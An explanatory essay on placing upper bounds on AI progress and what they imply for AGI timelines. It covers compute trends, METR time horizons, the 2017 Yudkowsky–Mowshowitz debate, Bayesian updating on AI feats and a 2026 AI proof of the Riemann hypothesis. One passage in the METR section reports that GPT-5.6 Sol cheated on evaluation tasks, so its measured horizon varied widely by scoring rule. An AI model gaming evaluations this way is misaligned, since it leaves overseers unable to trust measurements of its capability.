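# Upper bounds on near-term machine learning progress and what they imply about the timeline to AGI

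## What it means to put an upper bound on AI progress

An upper bound on AI progress is a claim that AI will advance by no more than a stated amount within a stated period. For example, a forecaster might claim that no company will train a model with more than a given amount of computing power before 2030, or that no AI will design a robot that wins a university competition by 2029. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Nobody can calculate directly when AGI will arrive, so forecasters reason from the pace of AI progress, including how fast it could possibly be.

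Suppose we knew the most AI could achieve by 2030. If that fell short of AGI, we could rule out AGI before 2030. To narrow down the later dates, we would also need to know how much progress was still missing and how fast AI could make it. Someone who had never expected AGI before 2030 might learn nothing about its date from the limit.

### Where forecasters put the threshold

The phrase "nearly all the cognitive work people do" is imprecise. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an older essay from a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, objected that such definitions do not settle whether a system has to surpass all humans, the best tenth of them or the median person. Informed people can also disagree about whether a particular model meets a definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically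 valuable work". In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reported that the writer Dean Ball thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

Surveys of researchers have used stricter wording. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Brauner and Korzekwa (2024) and their co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and the combined forecast gave this milestone a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two 50% dates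 are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the milestones ought to fall close together. The researchers answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so the dates are out of date, but the gap still shows how much the wording of a question can affect a forecast.

Other forecasters base the threshold on how useful AI is inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group uses "AGI" for a harder milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotra, in a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, applies a similar test to whole fields of work. A field reaches "parity" when losing the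 AIs would slow it down more than losing the humans would. People may still be better at many important subtasks then, so parity in AI research falls well short of AI that does every task better and more cheaply. Cotra calls the point of full replacement "supremacy", when removing the humans would raise output, as it already would in chess.

Cotra thinks a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave two dates in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast: around 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research, and about 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. A limit on what AI can do by the end of 2031 could therefore contradict his first date without affecting the second.

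### Inputs, measured capability and named feats

Forecasters have placed upper bounds on quite different things. Some bound the inputs to AI development (chips, electricity, money and data), which take time to build up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so an analyst can count construction sites today and predict with fair confidence how much computing power will be available in two years. The analyst still needs a theory of how computing power turns into capability to draw conclusions about AGI from that count.

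Others bound a measurement of capability, such as the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). A measurement is closer to the thing of interest, but its scale may mislead. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. Many benchmarks also have a maximum score of 100%. This limit comes from how the test is scored and doesn't limit the AI, which can keep improving after reaching it.

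One can also bound progress by naming a feat and predicting that no AI will perform it by a certain year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2017 over claims about what AI could not do within two years. Such claims are easy for a layman to understand and, if worded well, easy to check, but they are also easy to word badly. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did not expect AI to equal expert mechanical engineers or architects "anytime soon", a prediction that no event could refute because it set no date. The discussion then turned to whether there was a 50% chance that by July 2029 AI could design and program a robot good enough to win a university-level competition, and the reply was yes. Someone who wanted to set an upper bound could instead predict that AI will not be able to do this by that date.

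### Training compute and effective compute

Forecasters follow training compute more closely than any other input. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on one pair of numbers. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If that growth continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

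Developers also find methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better on a broad test of academic knowledge than GPT-3, from 2020, although the two used about the same training compute. Anson Ho, who gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calculates that it implies a two- to fivefold gain a year. Ho's best guess for the whole field is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

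That interval is very wide, and other sources do not narrow it much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Ho attributes the uncertainty to poor data, since companies often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a long trend. Ho also suspects that much of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

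Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a tenfold gain, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. At the ends of Ho's interval, it grows tenfold or 250-fold. Even if we knew exactly how much training compute would be available, the low and high estimates of effective compute would differ by a factor of 25 after one year and, at constant rates, by a factor of 625 after two. Capability depends on effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), for example, treats the length of task an AI can do as a function of it. A limit on chips therefore puts an upper bound on capability only if something also limits the gain from better methods.

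The formula simplifies by treating the gain from better methods as the same at every scale. Experiments that Ho describes suggest that the gain varies with scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some measured algorithmic progress may therefore depend on growing compute, and would fade if the growth stopped. The AI Futures Project has a more basic concern, which is that "the same performance" requires some measure of performance, so effective compute cannot be entirely separate from the capability it is supposed to explain.

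### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes to do the task. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line along which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

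chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With β equal to 1, it is a quarter of *h*.

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. These minutes measure how long the tasks take people; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human times are those of a capable person new to the project, so the result does not mean that the model can do any five-hour piece of office work. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would reach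 years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, while the 90% horizon on the same tasks would be more like hours or days.

The time horizon has grown exponentially, so forecasters describe its growth by its doubling time. METR finds a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster rate. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-tested a smaller set of models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

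The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A prediction that no model would pass 100 hours by that summer would have been right under the first two scoring rules and wrong under the third.

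### Upper bounds, medians and binding limits

Most published forecasts of AGI are medians, meaning that the forecaster sees a 50% chance of AGI arriving before the given date. An upper bound on progress leaves little or no chance of an earlier arrival. People often confuse the two. For example, Okoone's *Full automation of coding by AI is at least five years away*, an article for business readers, took its headline from a forecast centred on February 2032. The words "at least" wrongly present the forecast's central estimate as the earliest possible date.

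Medians can also change quickly. In the first months of 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project moved up their median dates for Automated Coder. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project has since made clear that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts are still medians rather than bounds, because even under that assumption Kokotajlo and Lifland each allow a 50% chance of an earlier date.

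An upper bound can be true without affecting a forecast. Suppose a driver sets out to visit family in a town 100 kilometres away, in a car with a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour. The trip must take at least half an hour. But the driver keeps to the road's speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, so the family expects the car in two hours. They would expect it at the same time if its top speed were 300, so the top speed is a non-binding bound, meaning that the forecast would be the same without it. The speed limit is binding because the family would expect the car sooner without it.

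Whether a bound on AI progress is binding depends on what the forecaster already believed. Suppose someone could prove that high-level machine intelligence will not arrive by 2027, and the proof revealed nothing else about the pace of AI. The researchers in the 2023 survey would have to move the 10% chance they had given to arrival by then to later years. Their median would shift from the year in which their original forecast reached 50% to the year in which it reached 55%, a modest change. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, in mid-2026, gave Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Proof that it could not arrive before 2030 would eliminate the 60%, and half of the remaining probability would fall before 2035. The forecaster's median would therefore move from some date before 2030 to January 2035.

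## The dispute of 2017 about what AI could not do within two years

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about whether an AI expert who is sure that AGI is decades away must also be able to say what AI cannot do within the next two years. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had argued that nothing short of AGI itself would convince everybody that AGI was close. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, agreed with that conclusion but thought that one of the arguments for it was unfair to the experts.

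### Yudkowsky's question to the panel

The title of Yudkowsky's *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) alludes to a 1968 psychology experiment in which Latané and Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who sat alone responded 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing. People in a group glance at one another, see calm faces and stay where they are. A fire alarm gets them out because everyone hears it, so nobody has to fear looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected no such alarm for AGI. He thought experts would dispute the signs until the end, and that anyone who put off safety work until the signs were clear would start too late.

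One of his reasons was that the experts who placed AGI decades away did not seem to have a worked-out theory of how AI progresses. At a conference, he had listened to a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within the next two years. After a silence, two panellists replied, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. Their answers were a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI systems then got 50 to 60% of the schemas right, and the panellist felt confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years. A paper that could have appeared within 44 days of the conference reported up to 70%.

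Yudkowsky cared more about the panellists' silence than about their answers. He argued that anyone who can tell what will still be impossible after ten more years of research should be able to rule out much more for the next two years, and should have examples ready. The panellists had none ready, so he concluded that they had not thought their long-range view through and were saying what their audience expected to hear. He also pointed to a survey in which 352 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 44 years, but the same chance that they would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. Researchers in the 2023 survey contradicted themselves in the same way.

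Whatever AI cannot do within ten years it also cannot do within two, so a panellist who believed that AGI was more than ten years away could have answered "AGI". But Yudkowsky had asked for the *least* impressive feat, which means the tightest upper bound that the panellist would defend, and the belief that AGI is more than ten years away does not imply any tight bound. To draw his conclusion from the panellists' silence, Yudkowsky also needed the premise that a ten-year forecast has to be built from forecasts for shorter periods, and Mowshowitz argued against that premise.

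### Wright, Fermi and the failed predictions of experts

Yudkowsky also argued from history that experts cannot see a breakthrough coming in their own field. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky explained that experts say "fifty years" when they do not see how to do something, and that this feels much the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He added that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, while everyone else judges how far away it is from what they know themselves. Tools also improve, and he estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week most of what the whole field could do with neural networks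 five years earlier.

The essayist Gwern gives a related reason in *Technology Forecasting*. Pessimists tend to imagine one way of building a technology, find a step that looks unlikely to work and conclude that the technology will fail, even though only one of the possible routes has to work. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%.

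In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird examined the historical cases, which the philosopher Toby Ord had also used in his book *The Precipice*. Aird pointed out that the evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech Wright himself gave in Paris in 1908. Wright may have embellished or misremembered the story, or he may have said "fifty years" in a moment of frustration without meaning it as a forecast. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten percent. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen, so Fermi may have made no error.

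A commenter on Aird's essay was not persuaded about Fermi, arguing that he evidently lacked most of the information he needed, since only a few years before he built a reactor he still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. The commenter added that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, their listeners cannot tell a 10% chance from a negligible one. This seems right to me about the public, since most people hear experts' adjectives without their numbers.

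Aird's more damaging objection is to how the cases were chosen. Anyone looking for failed predictions will find four, whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. Four such cases are therefore almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong, though they do show that an expert's denial doesn't settle the matter. Aird agreed with much of what Yudkowsky and Ord concluded, and objected only to the weight they put on these cases.

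### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz replied within days, in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*. He granted that most talk about AGI had no real theory of machine learning behind it, but thought it unfair to infer this from the silence.

Even someone with a complete theory would need time to answer the question. They would have to decide how sure "very confident" is, since people use the phrase for anything from under 90% to over 99%, and whether "impressive" means difficult for researchers or amazing to the public. Then they would have to search through everything AI might do in two years for the least impressive thing they could still rule out. Few people have done this search in advance, because the question is rarely asked.

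Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was also in the room, and both writers remarked that he might set his company to work on whatever the panel called impossible. Similarly, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, he irritated Leo Szilard into looking for a way to release it, and Szilard came up with the chain reaction.

Panellists also had little to gain by answering. If ten of them each named a feat with a 98% chance of not happening, the chance that at least one would happen anyway is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and people would remember that one. The real risk is higher. Mowshowitz doubted that his own off-the-cuff 98% would prove right 98% of the time, and answering meant naming the feat closest to the edge of what a person feels sure about, where mistakes are most likely. He thought the panel deserved credit for stopping to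 think.

Mowshowitz's excuse for the panellists' silence leaves open whether they had a theory, and he suspected that most did not. Experts have a reason to say "decades" whatever they believe, because they will look foolish if they predict AGI soon and it fails to arrive, but nobody will care what they said if it comes earlier than they predicted.

He then questioned whether a long forecast has to rest on short ones. He had watched two well-informed people argue at length about when AGI would arrive, and the conversation changed his own view considerably even though neither of them made a concrete short-term prediction. One of his readers pointed out that scientists can predict the climate decades ahead without being able to predict next month's weather. Long forecasts can therefore be easier than short ones, but climate scientists know what drives the long-term average, such as the amount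 of greenhouse gas in the air. A forecaster who says that AGI is decades away still has to name a comparable cause.

### Why most long forecasts leave the next two years open

Mowshowitz listed a number of views that would put AGI decades away. They have very different consequences for the next two years.

| Why AGI would be decades away | What to expect in the next two years |
|---|---|
| Machine learning is close to its limits | Few new abilities |
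| Research problems get exponentially harder | A slowdown, though it may start later |
| Problems get harder while spending on research also grows | Progress that depends on the money; a new feat matters mainly if it attracts more |
| Companies pursue profit and high test scores, and that path does not lead to AGI | Possibly great advances in anything profitable or easy to score |
| Civilisation collapses, stops AI research or loses the ability to carry out such a project | Possibly great advances before that happens |
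| So much progress is missing that decades remain even at top speed | Anything that AI can reach at top speed |
| AGI needs a kind of thought that machine learning lacks | Possibly any task that does not need that kind of thought |

People who believe that machine learning is close to its limits should have been able to answer Yudkowsky, because their view rules out most new feats. The other views rule out very little within two years except AGI or something close to it, and imply what Mowshowitz called a "non-binding upper bound".

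Someone who believed in 2017 that the pursuit of profit would never lead to AGI might also have been confident that AI would not translate novels as well as a professional by 2019. Had they learned that it would, their date for AGI would have stayed about the same, because they never thought that profitable tasks were the obstacle. Their bound on translation was non-binding, so they could have been badly wrong about it and still right about AGI. Yudkowsky's question is therefore a good test of people who expect AI to stall soon, but a poor test of people who expect it to advance quickly and still fall short of AGI.

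### Whether a new feat means fast progress or an easy problem

If these views allow for impressive feats in the short run, then a feat need not change the expected date of AGI much. Mowshowitz wrote that it "teaches us more about that problem's difficulty" than about the speed of machine learning. His examples were Go and two-player (heads-up) no-limit poker, both of which AI had recently mastered. He concluded that games with clear rules, a compact description and a vast number of possible continuations are easier than people had thought. He added that we should perhaps still revise our estimates of progress, though not by much.

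Yudkowsky had similarly argued in his own essay that people do not know in advance which tasks a computer can do by some simple shortcut. The first impressive tasks that computers can do will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so early successes make AI look more capable than it is. He called this adverse selection, and thought it partly excused the habit of no longer calling something AI once a computer can do it.

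A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Mowshowitz's reply appeared, objected that one can say "the problem was easier than we thought" after any feat. Someone who never shortens their AGI timeline after a success or lengthens it after a failure holds a view that no evidence can refute. Lengthening the timeline after failures while ignoring successes is worse, because it is inconsistent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far each side is right. Let "near" mean that AGI will arrive within ten years, say, and "far" that it will not. Then

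odds of near after the feat = odds before × (chance of the feat if near ÷ chance of the feat if far)

Suppose that a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. A strict forecaster thinks that AI has a 50% chance of achieving some feat in the next two years if AGI is near, and a 25% chance if it is far. If AI succeeds, the odds double to 1 to 2, or 33%. A tolerant forecaster, who expects impressive feats either way, gives the same feat a 50% chance if AGI is near and a 45% chance if it is far.

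| Forecaster | Chance of the feat if near | Chance of the feat if far | "Near" after success | "Near" after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.25 | 33% | 14% |
| Tolerant | 0.50 | 0.45 | 22% | 18.5% |
| Immovable | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% |

The reader's complaint fully applies only to the immovable forecaster. The tolerant forecaster's estimate would rise from 20% to 21.7% after a success and fall to 18.5% after a failure. Before the test, this forecaster gives success a probability of 0.46 and failure 0.54, so the average of the two results is 0.46 × 21.7% + 0.54 × 18.5%, which is the original 20%. This balance is what the reader meant by consistency. Forecasters can't expect in advance that the evidence will, on average, raise or lower their estimate.

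The same demand applies to people who expect AGI soon. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that those who fear an AI catastrophe should seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and things feel much as they did in 2025. Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today" precisely, the same difficulty the panel had with "impressive".

The inference about easy problems can produce the tolerant forecaster's numbers. Suppose this forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard for AI. If it is easy, AI will solve it with probability 0.85, whether AGI is near or far. If it is hard, the probability is 0.15 when AGI is near and 0.05 when it is far. The overall probability that AI solves the problem is then 0.50 if AGI is near and 0.45 if it is far. When AI solves the problem, the probability that it was easy rises from 50% to 92%, while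 the probability that AGI is near rises only from 20% to 22%. Mowshowitz's inference is therefore sound for anyone who seriously suspected beforehand that the problem might be easy.

### Why ten feats count for less than ten times one

Small revisions add up. If AI achieves ten feats out of ten, and the feats are independent, the tolerant forecaster multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.45 ten times, raising the probability from 20% to about 42%. After fourteen straight successes, "near" becomes the more likely of the two hypotheses. A tolerant forecaster who is still at 20% after a long run of successes has made a mistake. Failures lower the probability, so if AI achieves only five feats out of ten, it ends up at 21%. Successes make the news but failures rarely do, so a reader could easily mistake five out of ten for five out of five.

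Real feats are also far from independent, because one advance in method can produce many of them. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open mathematical problems on a single day. If the tolerant forecaster treated these as 700 independent feats, their odds that AGI is near would grow by a factor of about 10³², which is absurd. After the first few dozen solutions, anyone would have expected the same system to find more, whether AGI was near or far.

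To account for this, the forecaster has to ask how likely each feat was given the earlier ones. Suppose that after a first success, each further feat has a 0.90 chance if AGI is near and 0.88 if it is far. Ten successes then raise the tolerant forecaster's estimate from 20% to 25%, instead of to 42%. A feat that depends on a new method, or is in a field where AI has been weak, changes the estimate more than another success of a familiar kind.

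### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some people had expected this to require real progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky concluded that the match mostly showed that a computer can play excellent chess with techniques that are of little use elsewhere. Such techniques could have worked even with AGI a century away, so the victory was nearly as likely if AGI was far off as if it was near.

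He judged AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, differently. Its designers had applied fairly general learning methods to one game. He inferred from their paper that existing techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected, and that what the human brain does when playing Go is easier to imitate than he had thought. Mowshowitz instead mainly lowered his estimate of how hard such games are.

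The two readings are compatible because they concern different evidence. A computer's victory at Go is weak evidence about AGI, since Go may have been easy, but its winning by a general method is stronger evidence, because general methods are more likely to work this well if AGI is near. Yudkowsky did not claim to know how much stronger. He wrote that one would need to watch a thousand Earths to learn whether a victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

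### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Nine years later, AI solved much harder problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem posed by Paul Erdős. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. After the mass release in October, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He published the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

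Few people had expected the solution. Six months before the announcement, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) described a problem so intimidating that hardly anyone was working on it. Days before the announcement, the central estimate for a solution on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved before the end of the year.

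The proof, however surprising, is evidence that AGI is near only if it was more likely in a world where AGI is near than in one where it is far. If a forecaster gave the proof a 10% chance in both cases, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the forecaster's estimate should not change.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that with earlier proofs, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it.

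Choosing the problem beforehand removes the adverse selection that Yudkowsky described in 2017, because people no longer pick the problem after seeing that AI has solved it. This has a large effect on the calculation. If the tolerant forecaster had given only a 5% chance, instead of 50%, that the problem was easy for AI, and kept all other numbers the same, the chance of a proof would be 0.185 if AGI is near and 0.09 if it is far. A proof would then raise the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 34%, about as much as for the strict forecaster. It would also raise the probability that the problem was easy from 5% to 39%.

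People may remember the advance warnings as clearer than they were. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) meant to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another example, but found on checking that the problem Alexander named was P versus NP, which is still open. If AI had solved P versus NP first, people would no doubt be writing that it had been named in advance.

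In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work over months. The project also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have no comparable library. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates instead suggested that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to a famous move that AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

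AlphaGo is the better comparison in method, but it could only play Go, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers everyday questions. Alpöge supplied the starting idea and steered Claude to the right setting for it, but by his own account Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His contribution is a good reason to deny that AGI has already arrived, which was one of Marcus's points, but it has less bearing on whether AGI is near.

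Marcus's argument about checking is stronger. A computer can check at once whether a step in a Lean proof is valid, and most work offers an AI no such feedback. Someone might therefore have expected AI to master mathematics while AGI remained far away. Williams describes this possibility as a world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Anyone who held that view before November would have considered the proof nearly as likely if AGI was far away as if it was near, so the proof should have changed their estimate of when AGI would arrive only a little. Marcus can claim some credit here, since he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. But Häggström recalls that in the same year Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis.

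Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, accepted that the problem may have been easier than expected. But if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, he replied, then finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may be too. He thought that when one problem after another turns out to be easy for AI, we should also lower our estimate of how hard the remaining obstacles to AGI are. The calculation above leaves that estimate unchanged because it treats the difficulty of each problem as a separate matter. Soares's argument is most convincing for obstacles where a computer can test a proposed solution, as in mathematics and some AI research. It is less convincing for work in which success is slow or difficult to judge.

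Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, also accepted that the proof pointed to short timelines, while noting that AI could do superhuman research before it could act with broad independence in the real world. If the order had been reversed, a sceptic could have said that AI was competent at everyday work but incapable of deep thought.

Some sceptics have since set a different test. Less than a week after the proof, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI could not be truly creative, because no AI had ever *posed* a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, treats this as moving the goalposts. The test would be fair if the researcher also said how much their view would change if an AI posed such a question.

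Many forecasters had already revised their timelines before the proof was announced. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days before the announcement, describes how a report from METR had led the AI Futures Project and others to do so. Their new estimates already reflected part of what they could have learned from the proof, so they had reason to update less on it than someone who had last considered the question in 2017.

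## From a limit on speed to an earliest date for AGI

One view Mowshowitz listed in 2017 was that AGI requires so much more progress that it is decades away even at top speed. To check this view, a forecaster has to turn a top speed into an earliest date. As with a car journey, this means dividing the remaining distance by the speed, but people know the length of a road much better than the distance to AGI.

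### The shortest possible time

Let *D* be the remaining distance, meaning the progress still needed to reach AGI, and let *r* be the greatest speed at which AI can advance, in the same unit per year. After *T* years AI has advanced by at most *r* × *T*. It reaches AGI only when it has advanced by *D*, so *r* × *T* has to be at least as large as *D*. Dividing by *r* gives

*T* ≥ *D*/*r*

The earliest date for AGI is therefore *D*/*r* years from now. The half-hour minimum for the driver's trip comes from the same division.

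Most measures of AI grow by multiplication, so forecasters usually count the distance in doublings. A quantity that has to grow from a present level *N* to a required level *L* must double log₂(*L*/*N*) times. A 32-fold increase, for example, takes five doublings, because 2⁵ = 32. If no doubling can take less than *d* months, then

shortest time = *d* × log₂(*L*/*N*)

The distance to AGI and the limit on speed have to be in the same unit. If the distance is measured in hours of human work and the limit applies to chips, the forecaster needs a rule for converting one into the other. Whitfill and colleagues provide one with a model in which the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, though they call one of the model's assumptions contestable.

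The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same formula to safety research. In his scenario, the monthly risk of catastrophe from the most advanced AI would be about 57 times a proposed legal maximum. Safety research would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company developing the AI devoted all its computing power to safety. Compliance would therefore take at least 17 months. Gan calls these 17 months only a necessary condition, because the company also needs computing power to develop the AI, and the whole project could take much longer.

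### Why the formula gives no latest date

An upper bound on speed gives an earliest date but not a latest one. If the driver gets stuck in traffic or turns back, it is still true that the trip takes at least half an hour. Likewise, AI could advance far more slowly than its limit allows, or stop advancing, without contradicting the formula.

To set a latest date for AGI, a forecaster would need to show that AI will advance by at least a certain amount each year and that the remaining distance to AGI is no greater than a certain figure. Evidence for a speed limit supports neither claim. For example, a shortage of electricity may show that companies cannot build data centres any faster, but it is no reason to think they will keep building them at that rate.

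It is also easy to use the wrong speed. Dividing the distance by AI's recent speed gives a projection, which could be too early or too late. It gives an earliest date only if there is a reason AI cannot go faster. A forecaster who had treated the average doubling time of the time horizon since 2019 as the shortest possible would have been wrong, because the horizon has doubled much faster since 2024.

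### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI has a time horizon of 8 hours and that AGI requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon then has to grow 250-fold, which takes about 8 doublings. If the horizon cannot double in less than 3.6 months, AGI is at least 29 months away. If the shortest possible doubling time is 7 months, AGI is at least 56 months away.

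Moderate errors in the two levels matter little, because the formula depends on the logarithm of their ratio. If AGI requires 4,000 hours instead of 2,000, the forecast date moves back by one doubling, or 3.6 months at the faster rate. Uncertainty about the present level can shift the date more. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans 2.1 doublings, or between seven and eight months at the faster rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's lowest and highest figures under different scoring rules are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 17 months.

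### When the distance is uncertain

Forecasters disagree far more about the required level than about the present one. Some may think a horizon of one working year is enough for AGI. Others may think AI has to go much further on METR's tasks before it can handle ordinary jobs, where instructions are vague and nobody scores the result. Starting from 8 hours, 16 doublings lead to tasks that would take one person about 260 working years, and 34 doublings lead to about 69 million. At that point the time horizon is only a scale for counting progress, because no real task is that long.

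| Remaining distance | Earliest date if a doubling takes at least 3.6 months | Earliest date if it takes at least 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 doublings | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |
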